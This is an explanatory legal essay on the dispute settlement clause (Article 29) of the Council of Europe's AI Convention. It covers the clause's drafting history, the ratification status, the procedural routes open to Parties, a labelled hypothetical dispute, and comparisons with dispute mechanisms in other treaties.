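# Dispute settlement under Article 29 of the Council of Europe AI Convention

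## The Convention and its clause on disputes

Article 29 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a one-sentence dispute settlement clause. It sets out how the treaty's members must handle disagreements about what the treaty means or whether one of them has followed it. Governments must seek a peaceful settlement through negotiation or another method they both accept, and the clause gives no court or tribunal the power to decide the matter for them. The Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 but had not entered into force by late October 2026, so no government has used the clause. Any account of how it would work has to rely on its text, its drafting and experience with other treaties.

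The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it, and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that enforces it. The member governments sit on its governing body, the Committee of Ministers. According to the Council of Europe's overview of the AI treaty, preparatory work began in 2019, and a Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part. Some future parties to the treaty will therefore be states that have never accepted the Strasbourg court.

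### What Parties take on

A Party is a state, or the EU, that has consented to be bound by the Convention and for which it is in force, while a signatory has only signed it. Under the text opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2024), Parties undertake to ensure that activities in the lifecycle of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The principles they must put into effect include human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. They must also provide remedies when AI activities violate human rights, seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and have measures to assess and reduce risks. Each Party must consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but the decision is its own.

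Most of these duties are duties to "adopt or maintain" measures. The Explanatory Report, the official commentary published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), explains that a Party may pass new laws or rely on existing ones, and that administrative measures can be enough. Article 1 adds that measures should vary with the severity and probability of harm. Because the standard varies with each Party's legal system, two governments could disagree in good faith over whether the same conduct meets it.

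The Convention's obligations vary most for private companies. Under Article 3(1)(a), every Party must apply the Convention to AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, Article 3(1)(b) requires a Party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the Convention's object and purpose. The Party can either apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which, according to the Explanatory Report, may include voluntary ones. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may amend the declaration at any time.

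The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page reproduces three such declarations. Norway and the EU will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures. The same practice by a private company might therefore put Norway in breach but not Ukraine, so a government with a complaint about another country's companies would first have to check that country's declaration.

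Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence from the Convention entirely, a formula the drafters borrowed from the Council of Europe's founding Statute. Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the Party's own democratic institutions. The Explanatory Report interprets this exemption narrowly. A dual-use system stays covered insofar as its intended uses are unrelated to national security, and so does regular law enforcement as long as national security is not at stake. Research on systems not yet available for use is also excluded, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Convention does not name anyone to decide between Parties whether an activity is excluded.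 A dispute over face recognition at a border, for example, could be entirely about whether the Convention applies.

The Convention relies mostly on follow-up to hold Parties to their commitments. Article 23 creates the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives that reviews how the treaty is working. The Conference can make recommendations on the treaty's interpretation and application, and is meant to help with the "friendly settlement" of disputes. Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. Article 26 assigns oversight within each country to one or more national bodies, which must act independently and impartially and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources.

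### Why consent comes first

A domestic court can hear a case against an unwilling defendant, but no court has that general power over states. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague, can decide a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. They can do so through an agreement about that one dispute, a clause in a treaty they have both joined, or general declarations made in advance. Arbitration also requires consent. The disputing sides set up a tribunal or agree to use an existing one, and its decision binds them.

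A court has "compulsory jurisdiction" when both states accepted its power beforehand, so that one can sue without the other's fresh agreement. The term is a little misleading, because the court's power still depends on consent. A treaty's dispute clause is a good place to give that consent, because governments draft it before they have a particular dispute they might lose. Article 29 does not provide this consent, so a court has compulsory jurisdiction over a dispute about the Convention only if both states have accepted it elsewhere.

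### What the sentence requires

The clause covers a "dispute between Parties", which excludes individuals, companies and campaign groups. Their recourse is through the domestic complaint procedures that Article 14 requires. The Convention does not define "dispute". International lawyers usually start from the 1924 *Mavrommatis* judgment, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, described a dispute as a disagreement on a point of law or fact, or a conflict of legal views or interests. One Party has to make a claim about the Convention and the other has to oppose it, so displeasure with another government's AI policy would not be enough.

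The disagreement must concern the "interpretation or application" of the Convention. A dispute over whether "national security interests" can include routine policing would concern interpretation, and one over whether a Party has in fact given people an effective way to complain would concern application. Most disputes would involve both. The drafting has a small flaw, because Article 29 refers Parties to Article 23(2)(e), which gives the Conference a role only in disputes about "application". This probably does little harm, since Article 23(2)(c) also allows the Conference to consider questions of interpretation and make recommendations on them.

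Under Article 29, Parties in dispute "shall seek a settlement". "Shall" makes this a legal duty, but "seek" requires them only to try. A Party would breach the article by flatly refusing to discuss a complaint, but not by negotiating honestly for years without giving way.

The disputing Parties must seek a settlement through "negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice". The plural "their" means that the Parties choose together and neither can impose a method on the other. Paragraph 155 of the Explanatory Report confirms this reading, stating that the Parties concerned shall agree on any procedure. For the range of methods, it refers to Article 33 of the Charter of the United Nations, which lists methods including negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration and judicial settlement. It adds that Parties may turn to the Conference of the Parties "by mutual consent"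 and "at any stage". Paragraph 154 describes the effect of Article 29 as an obligation to seek a peaceful settlement. The Explanatory Report is not an authoritative interpretation of the Convention, but here it matches the natural meaning of the text.

Article 29 imposes one duty. It sets no deadline after which talks count as having failed and no default procedure for Parties that cannot agree on one, and it does not provide for a binding decision. Even if a Party refused all contact, no body would have authority under the Convention to rule that it had breached the duty.

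### How the wording changed

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), dated 6 January of that year, already had an article on dispute settlement, Article 32. The organisation's *Modèle de clauses finales pour les conventions, protocoles additionnels et protocoles d’amendement* (2017), a non-binding set of model closing articles for new treaties, has none. Its six articles for conventions cover signature and entry into force, accession, territory, reservations, denunciation (withdrawal from the treaty) and notifications. The drafters of the AI Convention acknowledge in the Explanatory Report that they followed the models only "with some exceptions", and Article 29 is one of their additions.

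Later drafts show the clause getting shorter.

| Version | Role of the Conference of the Parties | Arbitration and the International Court of Justice | Paragraph on the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (Article 28) | First stop | Named as options | Present |
| December 2023 (Article 29) | First stop | Not named | Present |
| March 2024 (Article 29) | One option among others | Not named | Gone |
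| Adopted text, May 2024 (Article 29) | One option among others | Not named | Gone |

The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the committee's chair prepared in July, had the whole article in square brackets. Such brackets usually mean that negotiators have not settled a text. Under the article, Parties could settle disputes that the Conference could not resolve by peaceful means, including an arbitral tribunal whose decisions would bind them or the International Court of Justice, "as agreed upon by the Parties concerned". The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December, after a second reading, no longer mentioned the tribunal or the court, but the article was still in brackets.

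The negotiators removed the July draft's mention of a court, but this did not change when Parties can use one. Under either text, a dispute can go to a court or to arbitration only if both sides agree. The adopted clause still allows "any other peaceful means", which covers arbitration and the International Court of Justice as fully as the longer July wording did.

The deletion removed a reminder that governments could take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. If the treaty had named the Court, a government that proposed going there could have cited the text to show that the proposal was normal. This would have helped the EU little, because the Court's Statute allows only states to be parties to its cases.

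The change to the Conference's role may have mattered more. Both 2023 drafts covered a dispute "which cannot be resolved by the Conference of the Parties", which suggests that the Conference was to try first. On one reading, a Party with a grievance could have insisted on that step even if its opponent preferred to avoid it. A reluctant Party could also have used the wording to cause delay, by arguing that nobody had to negotiate until the Conference had met and failed to resolve the dispute. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Committee of Ministers sent to the Parliamentary Assembly in March, includes the Conference as one of several possible routes. The commentary attached to that draft already required mutual consent for using it. The Council of Europe adopted this clause, with a small change of wording, on 17 May 2024.

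The March draft also dropped a paragraph on the EU that had been in both earlier versions. That paragraph had barred the Union and its member states from using the clause in their relations with each other, and member states from using it for disputes between them about EU law. Its removal changes little, because Article 27(2) requires Parties that are EU members to apply EU rules among themselves on matters the Convention covers, and the EU's own treaties forbid member states to take disputes about those treaties to outside bodies. The paragraph might also have had no member states to restrain. According to the recitals of the Union's act on concluding the Convention, as reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU has exclusive competence and "only the Union should become a party". A trace of the lost paragraph seems to survive in the Explanatory Report, which still refers to the "first paragraph"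 of an article that now has only one.

It is harder to establish why the negotiators made these changes. The successive drafts show the changes but not the reasons for them, and the Explanatory Report does not discuss the earlier versions of the clause. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the other negotiation documents that are available and concluded that the level of protection in the treaty had fallen during the talks, a criticism that goes well beyond Article 29. No public record of the reasons for the changes to the dispute clause has come to light. The drafts are equally consistent with a government objecting to the mention of a court and with a committee cutting words that had no legal effect.

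### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

Article 29 will bind nobody until the Convention enters into force. Five signatories must first ratify, accept or approve the Convention, and at least three of them must be Council of Europe member states. These are the numbers suggested in the 2017 model clauses. The Convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed.

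On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) received that ratification on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău. *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), the Council of Europe's anniversary notice that September, called the EU the Convention's "first Party", though strictly there can be no Parties before entry into force. The Convention needed four more ratifications to enter into force. If all four had arrived on 23 October, it would have done so on 1 February 2027.

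Ratification by the EU would count towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. If the EU's 27 countries leave ratification to the Union, those three must come from the other 19 member states. Fifteen of the 19 have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The remaining signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Any of them could provide the fifth ratification, but not one of the three.

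## How two Parties would take a dispute through Article 29

Article 29 does not fix an order of steps. A Party with a complaint would normally check that the article applies, negotiate, propose taking the dispute to a neutral third party or the Conference of the Parties, and turn to a court only after that. But some governments accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction only over claims they were notified of six months in advance, so the first formal letter should already give that notice.

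### Checking that the clause applies

Both governments must be Parties, and the complaint must concern conduct after the Convention took effect for both of them. Conduct that began earlier and continues past that date still counts.

The lawyer should then read the other side's declarations and reservations. The declaration on private companies matters most, but others can also defeat a complaint. Ukraine's declaration to the Council of Europe excludes the territory under Russian occupation. Under Articles 33 and 34, a federal state may make a reservation when it ratifies. For matters that its constitution leaves to its provinces or states, the federal government would then only have to inform them of the Convention and encourage them to act. If the United States made that reservation, a complaint about a state police force might fail.

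The complaint should be in writing and should name the conduct, the articles it breaches and the remedy sought, so that the other Party is clearly aware of the opposing claim. In 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed a nuclear disarmament case that the Marshall Islands had brought against the United Kingdom. It found that no dispute existed when the case began, because the Marshall Islands' earlier statements had not made the UK aware of an opposing claim.

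A Party can start talks under Article 29 without showing that it was harmed, because the article requires only a dispute. A court might require proof of harm, although in 2012 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that any party to the United Nations torture convention could sue another for breaching it. Canada and the Netherlands later sued Syria under the same treaty, according to the ICJ's *Canada and the Kingdom of the Netherlands jointly institute proceedings* (2023). The same reasoning would probably apply to the AI Convention, which also protects people rather than trading benefits between governments, but no court has considered the question. Individuals and companies cannot use Article 29 themselves, although a government may take up their complaint.

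### Negotiating

Negotiation costs little and can stay private. Foreign ministries would usually lead, with the European Commission acting for the EU. Article 29 sets no deadline for negotiation, so the complaining government should propose one and keep a dated record of its offers and the replies.

A government will also need information from the other Party, such as how many companies follow a voluntary code or what a regulator has found. When it asks, it can cite Article 25(2), which requires Parties to exchange relevant information "as appropriate", including on risks from the private sector. The other Party could rely on the words "as appropriate" to refuse, but asking is quicker than waiting for that Party's first report, which may be two years away.

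A Party may amend its declaration at any time, so it could settle a dispute about private companies by agreeing to apply Chapters II to VI to them. It would not have to admit that its earlier measures were inadequate.

### Choosing another method

If talks stall, either side can propose one of the other methods in Article 33 of the UN Charter.

| Method | What the third party does | Who must agree | Cost | Binding result? |
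|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Helps the sides talk and may suggest terms | Both Parties and the mediator | Usually low | No |
| Enquiry | Establishes disputed facts | Both Parties | Parties normally share the commission's costs | No, unless the Parties agree to accept the findings |
| Conciliation | Examines the dispute and proposes terms | Both Parties | Parties normally share the commission's costs | No |
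| Arbitration | Decides the dispute | Both Parties, now or in advance | Often the highest, because the Parties pay the tribunal as well as their lawyers | Yes |
| International Court of Justice | Decides the dispute | Both states, now or in advance | No court fees, but legal costs over several years | Yes |

Enquiry suits a disagreement about what an AI system does. Conciliation is better for one about whether a government has done enough, because the commission can propose changes that neither side wanted to suggest first.

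The Parties could copy the conciliation rules in the Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes* (1957) instead of writing their own. Under those rules, each side nominates one of the five commissioners, and the two sides jointly choose the other three from third countries. The commission works in private and normally finishes within six months. The two sides split its expenses equally, and it can publish its record only if both consent.

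### Going to the Conference of the Parties

The disputing Parties can also ask the Conference for help. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report describes the Conference's role in disputes as "non-binding" and "consultative", and requires mutual consent. The Conference could therefore host talks or suggest terms, but it could not rule on who is right. Parties already fund its work, so this should cost them little beyond their own staff time.

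A Party could have difficulty getting the Conference of the Parties to meet. Under Article 23(3), the Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes the Conference "whenever necessary", and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. Paragraph 131 of the Explanatory Report is narrower, since under it the Conference "can only be convened" at the request of that majority or the Committee. The treaty text should prevail, because the Report is only a commentary. A single Party can therefore ask the Secretary General to treat its dispute as a reason to meet, but it cannot force a meeting. If there were five Parties, it would need the support of two others to form a majority. The Committee of Ministers is a less promising route for countries such as Canada and Japan, which have no vote there.

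The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the Convention's entry into force. Consensus means that nobody maintains an objection, so a single government could hold up the rules. The Convention does not specify what happens if the Parties miss the deadline, set a voting rule for recommendations, or bar the disputing Parties from taking part in the decision. Governments that want a usable dispute procedure should press for time limits and a voting rule while they negotiate the rules of procedure, before any of them is involved in a dispute.

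If the other side refuses the Conference's help, the complaining Party can raise the legal question in general terms. Article 23(2)(e) requires mutual consent for help with a dispute, but Article 23(2)(c) does not require it for recommendations on what the Convention means. The Party could ask whether a voluntary code can ever be enough under Article 3(1)(b), without naming the country it has in mind. It could also use Article 23(2)(a), which includes the effects of Parties' declarations among the subjects for consultation.

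A recommendation would not bind anyone, but the Explanatory Report says Parties are expected to take it into account in good faith. It could also help in a later case, since the International Court of Justice accepted in its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling that recommendations adopted by consensus or unanimously may be relevant to interpreting a treaty. However, the government under criticism also sits in the Conference and could block the recommendation if the rules require consensus.

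### Finding a court outside the Convention

A state can accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice even after another state has filed a case against it, as Penny (2026) notes in *Compulsory in Name Only*, an article on Canada's relations with the Court. If the respondent will not accept jurisdiction, the applicant's lawyer has to find an earlier treaty or a pair of general declarations in which both states accepted it.

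The 1957 treaty is the most useful. Its Article 1 requires members to submit their international legal disputes to the Court, including disputes about the interpretation of a treaty. It had 14 members in August 2026, according to *European Convention for the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Four of them have also signed the AI Convention in their own names: Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The other ten are EU countries.

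Article 29 should not block this route. Under its Article 28, the 1957 treaty does not apply to disputes that the states have agreed to settle by another procedure. In legal disputes, however, members may not rely on an agreement that lacks a procedure "entailing binding decisions", and Article 29 has no such procedure. A reluctant government could object that the Explanatory Report requires the Parties to agree on any procedure, but they agreed to this one when they joined the 1957 treaty.

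A member's reservations to the 1957 treaty can also block a case, and a state can delay one by insisting that its own courts finish first if the subject falls within their competence. Leaving the treaty, however, takes six months' notice, and a departing state must still answer for earlier events if the other side files within a year. If the losing state does not comply, the winner can turn to the Committee of Ministers, which can only make recommendations.

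The alternative is for both Parties to have made declarations accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Penny counts 74 states with such declarations, 58 of them with at least one substantive reservation. A 2017 Council of Europe paper listed Georgia, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the states with declarations, and Canada and Japan also have them. A respondent can rely on the applicant's reservations as well as its own.

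Article 29 is a bigger problem because the British and Canadian declarations exclude disputes that the two sides have agreed to settle by "some other method", and a respondent could argue that Article 29 is such an agreement. The respondent could cite the Southern Bluefin Tuna case of 2000, in which an arbitral tribunal relied on a fisheries treaty clause offering a choice of peaceful means when it refused to hear a claim against Japan. However, that clause expressly required consent "in each case" before a dispute went to court or arbitration.

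The International Court of Justice took a narrower view of such exclusions in Somalia's case against Kenya in 2017. Kenya's declaration had almost the same wording as Canada's, and the Court held that a memorandum about agreeing on a sea boundary did not trigger the exclusion. Like that memorandum, Article 29 does not select a method of settlement, and going to court is one of the means it allows. The better view is that Article 29 leaves the declarations intact, but the other Party will probably contest this.

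Penny identifies a more serious weakness in the UK and Canadian declarations. Both countries require six months' written notice of a claim and may change or withdraw their declarations with immediate effect, so each can remove the Court's jurisdiction after receiving notice and before the other side can file. Penny concludes that Canada's acceptance is now compulsory only in name and that the UK's probably is too. Withdrawing in response to a claim would be politically damaging, but the Court would be unlikely to prevent it. Both countries also exclude disputes with Commonwealth members, so neither could use these declarations against the other.

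The EU cannot be a party to a case before the Court, so none of this helps it. EU countries that joined the Convention themselves would still be barred from taking disputes with each other about EU rules to outside courts. In 2006 the EU's own court held that Ireland had broken EU law by suing the United Kingdom, then a member, before an outside tribunal over a nuclear plant. Article 27(2), which puts EU rules first between EU members, also covers other Parties to the extent that those rules bind them. It could therefore apply to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which follow many EU rules through the European Economic Area.

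### If the dispute remains unresolved

A Party might want to suspend the Convention towards a government that ignores it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose rules on this largely reflect customary law, allows suspension only for a "material breach", such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A Party acting alone must normally show that the breach specially affected it. The rules also exempt provisions for the "protection of the human person" in humanitarian treaties from suspension. How far that exception covers the AI Convention is untested, but suspension would make little practical sense anyway, because Norway would not put pressure on the United Kingdom by ceasing to protect people in Norway from AI abuses.

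Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state takes to make another state comply with its obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual limits in 2001. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate and must not affect fundamental human rights. For example, a government might suspend a technology cooperation agreement, but it could not expose the other country's citizens to unlawful surveillance. The Commission left open whether a state that has suffered no injury may take countermeasures. Such a state can still use unfriendly but lawful measures, such as ending voluntary cooperation.

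Any Party can also leave the Convention without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month notice period, so a notice received on 15 January 2028 would take effect on 1 May 2028. The departing Party would remain responsible for any earlier breaches. Leaving would defeat the complaining Party's purpose, because it would lose its right to insist on the other Party's future compliance.

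### An invented dispute, with three pairs of Parties

The facts here are invented. The fifth qualifying ratification arrives on 10 March 2027, so the Convention enters into force on 1 July 2027, with Canada, the EU, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom among its Parties. The Conference must adopt its rules by 1 July 2028, and the first Parties must submit their reports by 1 July 2029.

The UK has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" for private companies, and relies on a voluntary code. A British company that has not joined the code sells software that rejects job applicants, including people in Norway and the EU, without explanation. Norway and the EU complain that a code companies are free to ignore does not address the risk. The UK replies that the Convention leaves the choice of measures to each Party and that the Explanatory Report accepts voluntary ones.

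**Norway and the United Kingdom.** Norway writes to the UK on 1 October 2027, setting out its claim and its intention to go to the International Court of Justice if talks fail. Under the British declaration (International Court of Justice, *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2017), Norway could not file until 1 April 2028. The UK could withdraw the declaration before then, so Norway would do better to rely on the 1957 treaty.

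That route is promising but not certain. When the UK ratified the 1957 treaty in 1960, it rejected the arbitration chapter. Its declaration, as published by the United Nations, also appears to carry over the reservations that then applied to its acceptance of the Court. If those reservations excluded disputes that the parties had agreed to settle by another method, the UK would cite Article 29 and Norway would answer with Article 28 of the 1957 treaty. The six-month notice rule dates from 2017 and would apply under that treaty only if the UK had added it by a separate declaration. The Dutch page omits even the 1960 declaration, so Norway should ask the Council of Europe for the full list of declarations before it files.

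The UK would be in a stronger position if it brought the complaint. Norway's declaration, published by the International Court of Justice (1996), renews every five years unless Norway gives six months' notice before the period ends. If it renewed as usual in October 2026, Norway could not end it before October 2031. The UK would still have to give Norway six months' notice, because the UK's own reservation also applies when the UK is the one complaining.

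**The EU and the United Kingdom.** The EU cannot go to the International Court of Justice, and Germany could not sue in its place under the 1957 treaty, because Germany would not be a Party to the AI Convention. The European Commission could propose conciliation or arbitration, but the UK would have to agree. A tribunal ruled in 2025 on a dispute between the EU and the UK over a British ban on sandeel fishing, but its authority came from their 2020 trade agreement and does not extend to this Convention. If the UK refused every proposal, the EU's best remaining option would be to seek a recommendation from the Conference on what "appropriate measures" means. That might be difficult until the Conference had adopted its rules.

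Suppose now that the company and the voluntary code are Canadian, and the rejected applicants live in Japan. Neither country belongs to the 1957 treaty, so Japan would have to rely on the two countries' declarations. Japan's declaration covers disputes "not settled by other means of peaceful settlement", as quoted by the conservation website Whales on the Net, so an unresolved complaint would qualify. The exclusions described by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, for surprise lawsuits and for marine living resources, would not apply.

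Canada's declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice is the obstacle. Under the text on the Court's *Canada* (2023) page, if Japan sent its letter on 1 October 2027, it could not bring a case before 1 April 2028, and Canada could withdraw its acceptance at any time before Japan filed. Canada could also argue that Article 29 is another agreed method of settlement. Japan could more realistically seek a special agreement, in which both governments put one narrow question to the Court or an arbitral tribunal. Canada might accept if it wanted a ruling on whether voluntary codes are enough, since other Parties could bring the same complaint against it.

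## How other treaties settle disputes and enforce their rules

A government in a dispute under Article 29 must seek a settlement, but it can reject every method the other side proposes. Other treaties differ mainly in what a government must accept without consenting again. Some require only talks, while others can subject it to a published evaluation, a court judgment or an inspection.

Treaties use four kinds of tools to settle disputes and enforce their rules. Dispute settlement deals with disagreements between particular governments. Monitoring is the regular review of all members, whether or not anyone has complained. Verification is an independent check of the facts, for example by inspectors, and sanctions penalize members that break the rules. A treaty can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to admit inspectors, but its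 dispute clause is about as weak as Article 29.

### The closest relatives

Article 29 resembles Article 45 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty that opened for signature in 2001 and has more than 75 members. Article 45 imposes the same duty to seek a settlement, but it also says that parties can submit a dispute to the European Committee on Crime Problems (a committee of government representatives), a binding arbitral tribunal or the International Court of Justice, "as agreed upon by the Parties concerned". The July 2023 draft of the AI Convention used the same phrase about a tribunal and the Court, so the negotiators probably started from the cybercrime clause and shortened it.

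The Council of Europe describes the three bodies as suggestions in its commentary on the cybercrime treaty, and adds that the governments concerned should agree on any procedure. Article 45 therefore cannot force a member to accept any more than Article 29 can. No government is known to have used Article 45 in the 25 years since the treaty opened for signature.

The cybercrime treaty's members have done more with monitoring. Article 46 requires them only to consult periodically "as appropriate", but they used it to set up a committee that assesses how countries have carried out selected articles and issues guidance on interpreting the treaty.

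The modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108+, goes further on paper. Members agree when they join to let a committee of their representatives evaluate their measures, and to contribute actively to the evaluation. Under the text published by the Council of Europe, the committee must review how members carry out the treaty and recommend measures to any that fall short. It decides by a four-fifths majority, and the country under review has no vote. With 38 members, if the other 37 all voted, 30 votes would be enough to adopt a recommendation against that country's wishes, though it would not be binding.

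The committee must also help members settle difficulties amicably. It meets at least once a year, and a third of the members can call an extra meeting, whereas the AI Convention requires a majority. Convention 108+ is also more specific about enforcement inside each country. National data protection authorities must be able to investigate and issue decisions on violations, and they may impose fines or other administrative sanctions. Article 26 of the AI Convention requires only that national oversight bodies have the "necessary powers".

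None of this had been tested by May 2026. Convention 108+ then had 34 of the 38 ratifications it needs to enter into force, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The secretariat has planned a first round of reviews for when that happens. Under the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the First Round of Evaluation under Convention 108+*, each member would answer a questionnaire, and the reviewers would compare its answers with legislation, court decisions and information about the regulator's resources.

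### Monitoring by independent experts

The Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's 2011 treaty on violence against women, relies on independent experts instead of government representatives to evaluate its members. The group, GREVIO, sends each member a questionnaire, takes evidence from campaign groups and can visit the country. It then publishes its report with any comments from the government. A committee of the members can follow up with recommendations. If GREVIO receives reliable information about a serious pattern of violence, it can also open a special inquiry, but it needs the government's consent to visit the country during the inquiry.

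A member cannot opt out of the evaluation or stop GREVIO from publishing its report. The group has completed dozens of first evaluations, and the Council of Europe's *Ukraine* (2026) announced another on 4 September 2026. Some governments have acted on the findings. GREVIO criticised Finland's definition of rape in 2019, and since 2023 Finnish law has defined the offence by lack of consent. Finnish campaigners had also demanded this change, so it was not due to GREVIO alone.

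The treaty's dispute clause, Article 74, is much weaker. Governments must first try negotiation, conciliation, arbitration or another method they both accept. The Committee of Ministers may set up further procedures, but both sides must agree to use them. There is no known dispute between governments under Article 74. Monitoring also has little influence over a government that wants to leave the treaty, as Turkey did in 2021.

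### Conciliation and courts as a fallback

Article 14 of the 1992 UN climate convention begins with almost the same wording as Article 29 but adds a fallback. If two countries have not settled a dispute within twelve months of one notifying the other, either can demand conciliation. The two countries appoint equal numbers of commissioners, who jointly choose a chair. Both countries must consider the commission's proposal in good faith. The Paris Agreement of 2015 adopts the same procedure.

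A country can also declare in advance that it accepts the International Court of Justice or arbitration for climate disputes with any other country that has done the same. Only a handful, including the Netherlands, have done so. The members never adopted the detailed rules on conciliation and arbitration that Article 14 calls for, and no country has used either procedure.

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee has been busier. It can open a case itself when a country fails to submit a required climate plan, and it has done so, but it cannot impose penalties. When governments wanted a legal ruling on climate duties, they used the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice instead of relying on Article 14. The Court gave its opinion in July 2025. An advisory opinion doesn't require a respondent's consent, but unlike a judgment, it doesn't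 bind governments.

Article 63 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, lets states in a dispute seek a binding decision. If negotiation fails within a reasonable time, either state can demand arbitration. If they cannot agree on how to organise the arbitration within six months, either can go to the International Court of Justice. A state can opt out of both arbitration and the Court when it joins, but it then cannot use them against other states.

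This treaty opened for signature in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, so Article 63 has not been used. The EU may join, as the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) shows, but it again could not be a party to a case before the Court.

Cases under older treaties with nearly identical clauses give some idea of what to expect. Belgium used the clause in the UN torture convention to sue Senegal, where Chad's former president Hissène Habré was living. In 2012 the Court ordered Senegal to prosecute Habré or extradite him. Senegal and the African Union set up a special court, which convicted him in 2016. Equatorial Guinea relied on a similar clause in the UN treaty against organised crime for part of its case against France. In 2018 the Court refused to hear that part because a dispute must fall under the treaty a government invokes,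 and this one did not.

### The Strasbourg court, and people harmed by AI

A state that joins the European Convention on Human Rights accepts the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg over complaints from individuals, organisations and other member states. The state cannot refuse the Court's jurisdiction in a particular case. Judgments are binding, and the Court can award compensation. The Committee of Ministers then checks whether the state has paid and has changed the law or practice that caused the violation.

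The Court has delivered more than 25,000 judgments, almost all on complaints by individuals and organisations. Governments have brought fewer than 50 cases against each other in over 70 years. Even with compulsory jurisdiction, governments rarely sue on behalf of other people. An AI treaty that let governments but not individuals bring cases to a court might therefore produce few cases.

If a state ignores a judgment, the Committee of Ministers can ask the Court to rule that the state has failed to comply. The Committee has done this twice. Azerbaijan released the opposition politician Ilgar Mammadov in 2018 while the proceedings were under way, and its Supreme Court later quashed his conviction. Turkey did not release the philanthropist Osman Kavala after the Court ruled against it in 2022.

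The Council of Europe can also expel a state, as it did Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022), Russia ceased to be bound by the convention on 16 September 2022. The Court can still judge what Russia did before that date, but Russia refuses to comply with its judgments. Expulsion also left people in Russia without the Court's protection against later abuses.

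An application to the European Court of Human Rights is the strongest international remedy for people harmed by AI in one of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, and it does not depend on the AI Convention. The applicant must show that a state violated a right in the European Convention on Human Rights, such as privacy or free expression, and must normally have tried the domestic courts first. The application is due within four months of the final domestic decision.

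The Court decided such a case in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Moscow police had used facial recognition to identify and arrest a man who had protested peacefully on the metro, and the Court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

The European Court of Human Rights does not hear cases against companies, so a person harmed by a private AI system would have to argue that the state failed to protect them. An argument of this kind succeeded in 2017, when the Court ruled against Romania because its courts had not properly protected an employee whose private employer had read his messages. An applicant could cite the AI Convention in support, since the Court often consults other treaties when it interprets human rights, but could not win by proving only a breach of the AI Convention.

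A state generally answers only for people within its jurisdiction, so in the invented dispute about British recruitment software, a rejected applicant in Norway would probably find it easier to complain against Norway than against the United Kingdom. Norway could sue the UK in the Strasbourg court without the UK's consent, and would have a stronger case if it complained about applicants living in Britain. The court cannot hear cases against Canada, Japan or the United States, which are not members of the Council of Europe, or against the EU, which has not joined the human rights convention.

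### Trade retaliation and weapons inspections

In the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government that complains about another member's trade rules must first hold consultations, usually for 60 days. It can then demand a panel, which the other side can delay for one meeting but not prevent. The panel's report becomes binding unless the losing side appeals or every member, including the winner, votes it down.

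If the loser does not comply within a reasonable time, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs. In 2019 the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate against up to $7.5 billion of European trade a year over subsidies to Airbus. In 2020 it allowed the EU to retaliate against about $4 billion of American trade over subsidies to Boeing. The two sides suspended their tariffs in 2021. Members have brought more than 600 complaints since 1995 and settled many of them before a ruling.

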